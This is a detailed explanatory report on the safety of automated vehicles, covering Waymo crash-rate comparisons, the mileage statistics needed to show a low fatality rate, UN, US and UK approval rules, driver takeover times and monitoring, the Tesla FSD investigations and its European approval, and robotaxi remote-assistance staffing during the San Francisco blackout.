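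Teoh and colleagues checked their count by looking for signs of police involvement in the reports. They found them in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the rest, and suggest that their count may therefore be too high. But those percentages imply police involvement in about 180 crashes, slightly more than the 159 they counted. This doesn't show that the count was too low, because police may take more interest in a robotaxi than in an ordinary car, but the check is only weak evidence that the count was too high.

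The comparison group was all 222 billion miles of non-freeway human driving in the same urban areas. That group includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it is easier than matching a careful driver. Waymo also served only part of each area. Around San Francisco, its cars drove mainly in the city itself, but the human figures include Oakland. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Slower roads could make crashes milder even if the software drove no better than a person.

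The difference varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on only two crashes. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent overall, although 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. The result for cyclists is very uncertain because Waymo had only three such crashes, a rate 1.19 times the human one, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 3.69.

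Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports the company's claim that its cars had 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo's team handled unreported crashes differently from the IIHS study, either by estimating how many there were or by focusing on serious crashes, which people report more often. Because the two studies had similar results, it is less likely that either method explains the gap between Waymo and human drivers. But the studies largely analyze the same data, since they cover many of the same miles and the IIHS study took its mileage from Waymo's paper.

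That record covers only Waymo. Other operators publish little or no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their rates in the same way. A city should not accept Waymo's results as evidence that another company's shuttle is safe. IIHS president David Harkey is similarly cautious in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), describing the cars as safer "on a limited scale".

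### How many miles a clean record takes

Nobody died in the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, but 50 million miles is too short a distance to show much about deaths. If fatal crashes happen at random at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in m miles is e^(−rm). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, that chance must be no more than 5%. This requires rm to be at least the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3:

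miles needed with no fatal crash ≈ 3 / r

In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, the benchmark that Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND used in a 2016 paper. If each death is counted as one fatal crash, autonomous vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than this.

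The distance required depends on the benchmark. In the IIHS study, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. That rate is for urban roads without freeways, and it counts a crash between two cars twice, once for each driver. With this benchmark, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. Drivers with that rate would have had about a one-in-three chance of covering Waymo's 50 million miles without a fatal crash, so the lack of fatal crashes over that distance is weak evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly.

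Waymo's driverless cars have since driven much further, reaching 170 million miles by spring 2026, according to *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026). That is beyond the lower target and well short of the higher one, but the record now includes a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. The Waymo was not at fault, but a fair comparison must include the crash because the human figures also count crashes involving blameless drivers.

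Each fatal crash increases the mileage needed to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below the benchmark:

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |

A system that falls short of these distances is not necessarily dangerous. A fleet with exactly half the benchmark fatality rate of 1.09 would have only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a fatal crash. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, but developers keep changing the software and adding new roads, so miles driven five years ago may be poor evidence of how safe the current version is.

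A small operator cannot realistically reach the target of 275 million miles, since ten shuttles that each drove 100 miles a day would need about 750 years. The city has to rely instead on the safety case and on events that happen often enough to measure, such as injury crashes and near misses. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, and Waymo claims 92% fewer serious-injury crashes, though Hawkins reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete.

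### Behaviour that other people can anticipate

A vehicle can crash rarely and still be hard to share a road with. If a shuttle stops abruptly whenever a plastic bag blows across its path, the drivers behind might brake in time and keep its crash record clean, while cyclists learn to stay well away from it. Predictability therefore needs its own criteria, such as how often the shuttle brakes hard for no visible reason, how often it forces others to brake, and whether it treats the same junction the same way each day. Obeying traffic law also matters for predictability, because a child getting off a school bus counts on other vehicles staying still.

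Crash data give only a hint of how predictable driverless cars are to other drivers. In rear-end crashes between two vehicles, Waymo's driverless cars struck another vehicle twice and were struck 13 times. Their rate of striking others was 91% below the human rate, but their rate of being struck was only 40% below it, and the confidence interval for the second figure just includes zero. The cars may sometimes brake in ways that surprise people, but careful driving would produce the same pattern, since drivers have more control over whether they hit the car in front than over whether someone hits them from behind. Researchers would have to examine how the cars were braking before those 13 crashes to tell which explanation is right.

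It may help people to know that software is driving. In October 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed a standard for cyan lamps that manufacturers could choose to fit to automated vehicles. The agency cites a survey in which over 80% of drivers wanted such a lamp, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). But the lamps could also lead some people to take advantage of a vehicle that predictably gives way. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* quotes a member of the public, Maxim Vovenko, who told the agency that drivers might cut in front of a vehicle if they expect it to yield.

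Overseers also need the system to be predictable. A remote agent can recognise strange behaviour only after learning what is normal, and a software update can suddenly change what is normal. The developer should brief overseers on such changes before releasing the new version.

### How the UN, the United States and Britain approve automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules on automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. One version, UN Regulation No. 185, is for places with a vehicle approval system, such as the EU and Japan, and countries that apply it recognise one another's approvals. The other, a global technical regulation, is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to write into their own law.

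UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month later. A binding UN Regulation normally takes longer, because countries have six months to object, so manufacturers should check the date for their market.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two draft rules, both covering level 3 automation and above. Under the drafts, the manufacturer must show that its system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. It must do this with a safety case and a safety management system for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. Regulators also audit the manufacturer's choice of test scenarios. After vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them and report significant safety events.

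The competent and careful driver is a higher standard than the average driver in the crash studies, but a vaguer one. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records that Britain proposed guidance in May 2026 under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the standard. One company might compare its system with a model of a good driver's reaction times, while another checks it against a list of good driving behaviours. Both could meet the standard after measuring different things, so approval authorities should publish the method along with the result. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international motoring federation, sensibly calls the UN rules the start of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as definitive proof of the technology.

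The United States has no federal standard for how well an automated vehicle must drive. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against standards that mainly cover equipment and crash protection. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes eight planned rulemakings that would adapt ten of those standards to vehicles without drivers, for example by reconsidering the need for sun visors. A separate project would develop repeatable tests of driving competence, but as of July 2026 NHTSA had not yet proposed a rule. The agency has also withdrawn AV STEP, a proposed programme for evaluating automated vehicles.

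The UN template could speed this up. Countries that signed the underlying agreement are expected to start adopting the template or explain in writing why they cannot, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). For now, federal regulators rely largely on crash reports, investigations and recalls, which come after something has gone wrong. An American city that wants evidence before a launch may have to ask the operator for its safety case, and should be wary if the operator refuses.

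Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle to be capable of driving itself safely and legally before the government authorises it as self-driving. Ministers must judge this against a statement of safety principles, which the Act requires them to write after consultation. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes Britain's roads safer overall.

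The second aim depends on more than how each vehicle performs. If cheap robotaxis drew enough people off trains and buses, the extra traffic could cause more crashes in total even if every robotaxi drove carefully. To detect this, the government would need to track casualties and traffic across the whole road network, in addition to reviewing operators' crash reports.

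## Supervising a partly automated car from the driver's seat

Supervising a level 2 car is easy to confuse with standing by in a level 3 car, because the two cars behave much the same. The main difference is who has to notice a problem. A level 2 system may steer towards a closed lane without warning, so the driver has to see the cones. A level 3 system has to detect the roadworks itself, early enough to hand over to the driver or stop.

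UN rules follow this division. Regulation 171, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, covers level 2 systems and leaves responsibility with the driver. Regulation 157 covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. According to the copy from MarkLines, an automotive data company, such a system must manage every situation while it is on, including failures, though the driver can override it at any time. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* lists an amendment that raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h from January 2023.

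Some level 2 systems now let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which makes the two jobs feel even more alike. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a UN working group received a proposal in April 2026 to let level 2 cars operate without requiring hands on the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. It also reports that Norway's representative had already warned that hands-off driving might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. His concern is reasonable, because a driver whose hands have been idle for an hour can easily forget that she must still watch the road.

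### From a failure to an effective response

Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h while its driver reads a message, and the lane ahead ends at a concrete barrier. Several things must happen before the driver can avoid it:

1. The system or the driver detects that something is wrong.
2. If the system detects it, an alert sounds and the driver looks up.
3. The driver works out where the barrier is, how fast the car is approaching it, and whether the next lane is free.
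4. The driver chooses between braking and changing lanes.
5. The driver's hands and feet reach the controls and use them.
6. The car slows down or changes direction.

The steps often overlap or happen out of order. A startled driver may grab the wheel before understanding the situation, and a quick swerve into an occupied lane is worse than a slower, well-judged response.

A level 2 driver who has been watching the road has already done most of the third step, while one who has been reading has to start from the beginning and may get no alert.

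### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies, most of them in driving simulators. It found that drivers took over sooner, on average, when the situation was urgent and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were slower if they had been holding a device or looking at something other than the road. Age had no consistent effect.

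Drivers who had already taken over once in the experiment were also faster. Companies that supply such cars to staff could therefore let them practise on a track first. But the benefit may be smaller on the road, because participants in an experiment expect another takeover request soon, while a commuter may not have had one for weeks.

Short takeover times are hard to interpret because urgency affects them. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers under no time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control. Some of the slower drivers could probably have taken over faster in an emergency. But a fast takeover in an emergency shows only how quickly a driver can reach the controls, and the driver may still not know what is in the next lane.

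Average takeover times also don't show how slow the slowest drivers are, and those drivers are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer. If drivers take 3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and their times follow a bell curve, about one driver in 44 will need more than 6 seconds. Real takeover times usually have a longer tail of slow responses than a bell curve does.

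In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a 2020 presentation of the results, Martens and Zhang point out that collisions come from these outliers. They add that the analysis measured how soon drivers took over, not how well they drove afterwards. A manufacturer that designs its warning around the average takeover time would therefore account for neither the outliers nor the quality of driving after the takeover.

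### What a warning is worth at motorway speed

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 36 metres a second, so it covers about 361 metres during a 10-second transition. A 2-second warning leaves the driver about 72 metres.

Stopping from that speed takes about 82 metres of hard braking on a dry road. If a warning sounded 2 seconds before the car would reach a barrier, a driver who braked instantly would still hit it at about 44 km/h. A driver who took one second to react, which is quick for someone who has to look up first, would hit it at about 97 km/h.

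To stop in time, the driver needs a warning at least this long:

minimum warning = takeover time + speed ÷ (2 × braking deceleration)

At 130 km/h, with a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the last term is about 2.3 seconds.

| Time until the driver brakes | Distance covered before braking | Total distance to stop | Minimum warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 36 m | 118 m | 3.3 seconds |
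| 3 seconds | 108 m | 190 m | 5.3 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 217 m | 298 m | 8.3 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 361 m | 443 m | 12.3 seconds |

The last row shows that a 10-second warning is too short for a driver who uses all 10 seconds before braking. A level 3 car therefore has to keep driving while it waits for the driver to take over, and brake if necessary. Regulation 157 requires the system to hand over safely and to be able to stop the car if the driver does not respond. The car's own screens must also stop showing films and other distractions as soon as the system issues a takeover request, but this does not stop a film on the driver's phone.

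How early the car can ask the driver to take over depends on the problem. If its map shows that its operational design domain ends at the next exit, it can give a minute's notice. A barrier just beyond a bend allows no such notice, and 361 metres is beyond the reliable range of many car sensors. In that case the system's own braking matters more than any request to the driver.

### Why attention fades

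People are poor at watching for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour.

Supervising a level 2 car on a motorway is a similar task. A driver who steers by hand constantly makes small corrections, and the car's response shows at once if her attention has slipped. When the system makes those corrections, her attention can wander for several minutes without any consequence. She may even be looking straight ahead while thinking about work.

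Telling drivers to concentrate harder is unlikely to prevent this or the learned carelessness that a reliable system encourages. Uber's safety driver in Tempe looked at her phone even though she was paid to watch the road.

The driver of a level 3 car may read, but may not sleep or climb into the back seat. China's new standard requires level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver is ready to take over, according to Qazinform's *China releases safety standards for autonomous vehicles*.

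### How a car monitors its driver

Cars mainly use three kinds of sensor to check on the driver:

| Sensor | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steering force sensor | Small turning forces on the wheel | Hands that rest without moving; a weight that imitates a hand |
| Touch-sensitive wheel | Contact with the rim | Where the driver is looking |
| Cabin camera | Head position, direction of gaze, closed eyes | Eyes behind some sunglasses; a driver who looks at the road but thinks of something else |

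If the driver seems inattentive, the car usually shows a message on the screen, then adds a sound or vibration, and finally warns the driver to take control. If the driver doesn't respond, many cars slow down, switch on their hazard lights and stop. Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, but less so than continuing at full speed with an unconscious driver.

Some systems also penalise inattention by temporarily locking the driver out of the automation. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* describes how drivers using the European version of Tesla's system get a "strike" if they look away during a manoeuvre. Lockouts give drivers a reason to pay attention beyond silencing the alarm. But they should begin only once the driver has taken control, because switching the system off while the driver is inattentive would create an emergency.

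UN Regulation 171 may soon require stronger driver monitoring and warnings, and make manufacturers check how their systems perform in use, under changes outlined in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a 02 series of amendments* (2026). Stronger monitoring is especially important if the rules also allow hands-off driving, because the car must then rely mostly on the camera to check that the driver is paying attention.

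### Whether monitoring changes behaviour

Warnings change what drivers do, though not always in the way their designers want. In 2024, the IIHS reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla with the older Autopilot system for a month. They received 3,858 attention warnings over more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot. The drivers usually responded within seconds, and fewer warnings escalated as the weeks passed.

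This result may look better than it is, because the drivers had also learned how little they had to do to stop a warning. About half the warnings came when they already had at least one hand on the wheel, so a slight tug was often enough. The study included few drivers and only one car, so it can't show how common this is. It also tested a system that relied on the steering wheel, and a tug should be less effective with a camera that follows the driver's eyes.

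The IIHS also rated the safeguards on 14 partly automated systems in 2024. It rated 11 poor and only one, from Lexus, acceptable. The ratings assess how well a system monitors and warns drivers, and do not directly measure crashes.

Cameras have limits too. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a level 2 system that also works on city streets, uses one to watch the driver. In September 2026, US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked federal regulators whether that monitoring works. His request was prompted by videos of 43 Tesla drivers asleep (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). The Vietnamese news site Soha, in *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật*, reports that NBC News found the videos and that some owners defeat the camera by covering it with a folded banknote.

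The videos suggest that the monitoring can fail when a driver is asleep, which is when it matters most. They don't show how often drivers fall asleep, because people rarely film attentive drivers.

Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that some Teslas display. According to Soha, it tells drivers that the car has detected drowsiness and that they should stay focused while using Full Self-Driving. He argued that a tired driver could take this as a suggestion to switch the system on. A safer message would tell the driver to stop and rest, because drowsy people supervise the system poorly.

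### Two crashes in China and the new standard

In March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was driving itself along an expressway in Anhui province, with the driver responsible for supervising it. Roadworks had closed the lane ahead, and the car hit a concrete barrier, killing three people. According to Xiaomi, the car warned of an obstacle and began to slow, and the driver took over, only seconds before the crash.

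The driver did respond, so the crash does not fit well with the usual story of an inattentive driver. Even a fully alert person can do little with a warning that comes so late. Recording the crash as having happened under human control would also be misleading, because the driver had only just taken over. American regulators avoid this problem by requiring companies to report serious crashes if a level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

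In Jiangxi province that October, a Changan car failed to detect a broken-down lorry in its lane and ran into the back of it, killing a family of three, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in that time.

Official investigators named the driver's distraction and over-reliance on the system as the main causes. That may fairly describe the driver's part, but it leaves the designers with the question of why the car kept going for 13 seconds without getting the driver's hands back on the wheel.

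China has since issued a mandatory standard for level 2 systems, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Such systems are now in 70% of new passenger cars in China, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). More than 30% can also follow a navigation route.

The standard sets requirements for how the systems perform, how they communicate with drivers and what data they record. It also covers user instructions and training. According to Beijing News' report on the standard (2026), it is more detailed than UN Regulation 171 on detecting the driver's state and includes extra track tests with set pass conditions. The government had started work on it in 2024, so the crashes cannot have prompted it, though they may well have made it harder for carmakers to resist the standard.

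City News Service also expects the new rules to end marketing phrases such as "L2.9 smart driving". No such level exists, and the phrase may lead drivers to believe that the car is almost level 3 and that they can look away most of the time.

### The American investigations into Tesla

NHTSA is investigating two kinds of failure in Full Self-Driving. One investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that broke traffic laws, for example by running red lights or changing lanes into oncoming traffic. It covered 2.88 million cars and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to a 2025 Xinhua report.

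The other investigation concerns poor visibility, such as glare or fog. Soha reports that NHTSA moved it to an engineering analysis in March 2026, usually the last stage before the agency decides whether to seek a recall. By then it covered 3.2 million cars and nine incidents, one of them fatal. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, says in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) and later letters that Europe should not approve such driving on thin evidence. In one of those letters, ETSC notes that the visibility investigation is also about the system's failure to warn the driver.

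An attentive driver can see a red light and brake, but in glare she may see little better than the car's cameras do. If the car gives no warning, she has no reason to think its cameras are impaired too.

Neither investigation shows how often the system fails per mile, because the reports NHTSA receives come from a very large fleet and many incidents go unreported. The investigations can still identify a defect, because running a red light is an error even if it happens rarely.

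It can be hard to tell whether the driver or the system caused a crash. *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes involving driver assistance. In one fatal crash, federal investigators confirmed that the driver had overridden the system, according to *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026). An override alone doesn't establish the cause, because a driver might override a system that was working well or try too late to correct one that wasn't.

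### Europe's decision on Tesla

Tesla needed approval before releasing the system in Europe, unlike in the United States. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it for use in the Netherlands in April 2026, and nearly a dozen other countries followed.

The approval used an EU procedure for technology that doesn't fit the existing rules. The applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require, as the Finnish transport agency Traficom explains. Ford had already used the procedure for hands-free driving on motorways, according to RDW. Tesla's system also works in cities and on rural roads, where drivers meet cyclists, pedestrians and junctions.

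RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says that the authority tested the system for more than 18 months and concluded that it is at least as safe as other driver assistance, "owing to the continuous and strict monitoring of the driver". The case for approval therefore depends heavily on the monitoring. The American videos are a good reason to publish the results of the monitoring tests, although they are not direct evidence against the European version, which watches drivers more closely. Popa reports that Tesla asked to keep the safety file sealed.

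In June, the Dutch authorities said that nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) with the software "without any relevant incidents", TechCentral.ie reports. At the rate that Teoh and colleagues calculated for human drivers in American cities, people would have had about 60 police-reportable crashes over that distance, although Dutch roads are different. The Dutch record is impressive if "relevant incidents" includes crashes of any kind, but it is little evidence of safety if the phrase covers only deaths.

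Tesla argues that its system prevents crashes, and chief executive Elon Musk wrote that France's delay "will result in deaths". The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, reports that the company's evidence for European regulators compared cars driven by its own professional engineers with cars driven by ordinary owners. The engineers covered at most hundreds of thousands of miles, while the owners' cars covered hundreds of millions.

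Seven road safety researchers told Reuters that this gap made it impossible to compare crash rates. At the American urban rate, human drivers would have only about 0.4 police-reportable crashes in 100,000 miles, which supports the researchers' view. Tesla used horn honking, indicator use and hard braking instead of crash rates. Hard braking may be somewhat linked to danger, but an engineer who signals at every turn might do so in any car. Tesla states in the study's fine print that its results are not "causal estimates".

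ETSC wants evidence that the system makes driving safer than the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires, such as automatic emergency braking, and that it doesn't introduce new risks. ETSC says no public evidence yet shows either. This test is stricter than the legal one of equivalent safety, but it is sensible for a product that its maker promotes as a way to save lives.

Another objection was that drivers could set the system to exceed the posted limit by up to 50%, which would have allowed 75 km/h in a 50 km/h street. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that RDW approved a lower cap of 10% in November. The car can now do at most 55 km/h in the same street, which cuts the braking distance from about 27 metres to 15. Sweden's transport administration had wanted Tesla to stop the system from exceeding the limit at all. It is hard to see why an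 approved system should help drivers break the law by any margin.

Tesla has also tightened its driver monitoring and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, which describes the driver's job much better. Stan (2026) reports in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* that Germany's transport minister had backed EU-wide approval by October. *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that France announced in December that it would vote in favour, and asked for closer monitoring of the system on its roads.

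EU countries are due to vote on EU-wide approval of Tesla's assisted driving on 15 December 2026. Approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A rejection would also end the national approvals. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before any EU-wide approval.

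If the vote succeeds, regulators could ask Tesla for a comparison that is still missing, between the same owners' driving on similar roads with the system on and off. The comparison would need to count crashes that happen soon after a driver takes over. Tesla should also report how often drivers ignore warnings, so that regulators can spot weak supervision before it shows up in the crash figures.

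## Supporting driverless vehicles from a distance

A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so its operator relies on staff who may be thousands of miles away. Most companies send each request for help to any agent who is free, rather than assigning agents to watch particular vehicles. A small team can support a large fleet this way because vehicles seldom need help at the same moment. When many do, there may not be enough free agents.

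### One request from start to finish

Imagine a robotaxi on a narrow street behind a removal van with its hazard lights on. The software cannot tell whether the van is queuing or parked. Senator Markey's office published seven companies' accounts of what happens next in a single file, which opens with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) and includes a letter from Waymo. At Waymo, the exchange would go roughly like this:

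1. The vehicle slows or stops, and its software sends camera images and a question.
2. A computer system assigns the request to a free agent who has passed the test for that type of question.
3. The agent studies the scene and answers, or suggests a path round the van.
4. The software checks the suggestion against what the sensors detect at that moment. In one of Waymo's videos, the vehicle delays a suggested route because a cyclist is about to ride into it.
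5. The vehicle moves off, the company's system logs the exchange, and the agent returns to the pool.

The exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the software controls the vehicle throughout. Waymo also says the software resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers. A count of requests would therefore exaggerate how much the vehicles depend on people. A better measure would be how often an agent's answer changes what the vehicle does, but no company has published that either.

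The check in step 4 protects against some mistakes better than others. The sensors can detect a cyclist in the suggested path. But the software requests help determining whether a lane is closed because the sensor data is inconclusive, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

### Assistance, remote driving and help on site

Companies use three kinds of human support, which differ in how much the person can do and what can go wrong:

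| Support | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Answers a question, approves a plan or suggests a path; the software drives | A wrong or late answer |
| Remote driving | Steers, brakes or accelerates from elsewhere | Delay or a lost connection |
| On-site help | Goes to the vehicle and drives, pushes or tows it away | Travel time |

Delay matters far more for remote driving. If images take a quarter of a second to reach the driver and commands take as long to return, a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres before it can respond to anything the driver sees, even if the driver reacts instantly. At 10 mph (16 km/h), it travels just over 2 metres.

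That is the maximum speed Tesla allows for remote driving, which its letter describes as a last resort that staff can begin only when the vehicle is at or below 2 mph. Waymo says that it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that lets its specialised American team prompt a stopped vehicle to move off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, staff had used the tool only in training. Whether this counts as driving is debatable, but at that speed it matters more whether somebody can see what is beside the wheels.

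After a crash, remote staff may do several of these jobs in a row. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, it stopped in its lane. An agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The student had minor injuries. Stopping first and moving later is safer than what happened in the Cruise case, where the car dragged a pedestrian while its software was trying to pull over.

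### What the companies disclose

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey compiled figures from the letters and follow-up questions. The delays below are for a signal travelling one way and do not include the time an agent takes to respond.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Driving licence | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (lorries) | Texas and Pennsylvania | US | Not disclosed |
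| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 100–140; worst case 500 |
| Motional | Nevada | US, except a few staff who cannot drive because of a disability | 300 from the vehicle, 80 back to it |
| Nuro | United States | US | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas and California | US, held for at least three years | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | US or Philippine | Median 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
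| Zoox | United States | US | Worst case 333 |

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. They need a local licence, a clean driving record and good English. Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places they serve and reserves the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions, for staff in the United States.

Working conditions vary just as widely. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, day or night, three or four days a week. May Mobility's staff work shifts of less than eight hours and must take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. No federal standard specifies which schedule is safe. May Mobility's seems more cautious because attention fades quickly in monitoring jobs, although agents who answer varied questions may stay alert longer than those who watch a quiet screen.

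Waymo judges its agents on correctness and speed, and immediately suspends an agent's certification after a mistake until the agent has retrained. Retraining makes sense, but such a strict penalty could discourage people from reporting errors nobody else has noticed. Aurora says it does not retaliate against staff who report fatigue or safety concerns. All these companies should make a promise like this, and a regulator should check that they keep it.

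In 2025, the testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme, including several days at one of the centres, and confirmed that the programme followed the AVSC's best practice for remote assistance. The audit is useful evidence about training and procedures, but it doesn't show how often agents give wrong answers or how long vehicles wait on the worst days.

### How many agents a fleet needs

The average number of busy agents depends on three things:

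agents busy on average = vehicles × requests per vehicle per minute × minutes per answer

If 1,000 vehicles each request help once every two hours and each request takes an agent one minute, the average number of agents busy at once is 1,000 × 1/120 × 1, or about 8.3. If a blackout causes each vehicle to request help every five minutes, the average rises to 1,000 × 1/5 × 1, or 200.

Even on a normal day, nine agents would not be enough, because requests come in clusters. Under the usual assumptions for call centres, in which calls arrive at random and vary in length, about half of the requests would wait with ten agents on duty, and only about 3% would wait with 15.

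Now suppose the company has a generous 20 agents on duty when the blackout begins, who together can answer 20 requests a minute. If no vehicle can proceed without an answer, and each then drives for five minutes before it needs another, only about 100 vehicles can be moving at any time. The other 900 wait an average of 45 minutes. The queue reaches about 850 vehicles within a quarter of an hour.

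In a surge, reducing the number of requests for help does far more than adding a few staff. Doubling the staff to 40 would still leave about 800 vehicles stopped. If the software could instead cross 19 out of 20 of the dark junctions without help, the workload would occupy an average of ten agents rather than 200, and the original 20 could cope.

Real vehicles can often proceed without an answer, so a company should expect shorter waits than these. But the example shows why the ratio of vehicles to staff is by itself a poor guide to whether a company has enough staff. Waymo has 70 agents for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, which may be ample on an ordinary day but far too few in an earthquake.

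Operators have other ways to handle a surge. Zoox says it monitors how busy its agents are and can take robotaxis out of service, call in more staff or transfer work to another centre. Taking vehicles out of service early is probably the most useful, provided they still have somewhere safe to go.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) says that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and these requests arrived in a "concentrated spike". The resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to congestion.

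The Voice of San Francisco reports almost 1,600 Waymo stoppages, with many cars stalled at junctions or in the way of emergency services. Even if every stoppage happened at a dark signal, there was fewer than one for every four crossings. The software apparently handled most crossings, but a car that stops in a busy junction can hold up everyone behind it.

Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. An agent who sees one vehicle's request at a time would struggle to work out that order, so someone should be watching a map of the whole fleet.

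City officials described the evening at a hearing on 2 March 2026. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. Dispatchers made 31 calls in total, the city's emergency department said in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A deputy fire chief said that one car entered an area it should have avoided and encroached on an emergency scene, so a firefighter had to leave other work to deal with it.

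Waymo and the city largely agree on the cause. According to the SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo blamed a surge in remote assistance requests for the slow responses to its cars and the delays on its hotline. Both also agreed that the city's first responders were moving too many disabled vehicles.

Waymo and Koopman differ more over whether the event was exceptional. Waymo stresses how unusual it was, with police directing traffic and residents told to stay at home. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". His view is more convincing. A long power cut is unlikely on any given day, but a company that runs a large fleet in an earthquake zone should expect one eventually and know how many requests its staff can handle.

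Waymo has since changed its system so that it can instruct all its vehicles to proceed more decisively at dark junctions during a wide outage. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports this from the company's evidence at the hearing. This is the right kind of fix because it reduces the number of questions sent to remote staff. But it also removes a human check when the streets are unusually confusing, so Waymo needs good evidence that the cars can cross those junctions safely without it.

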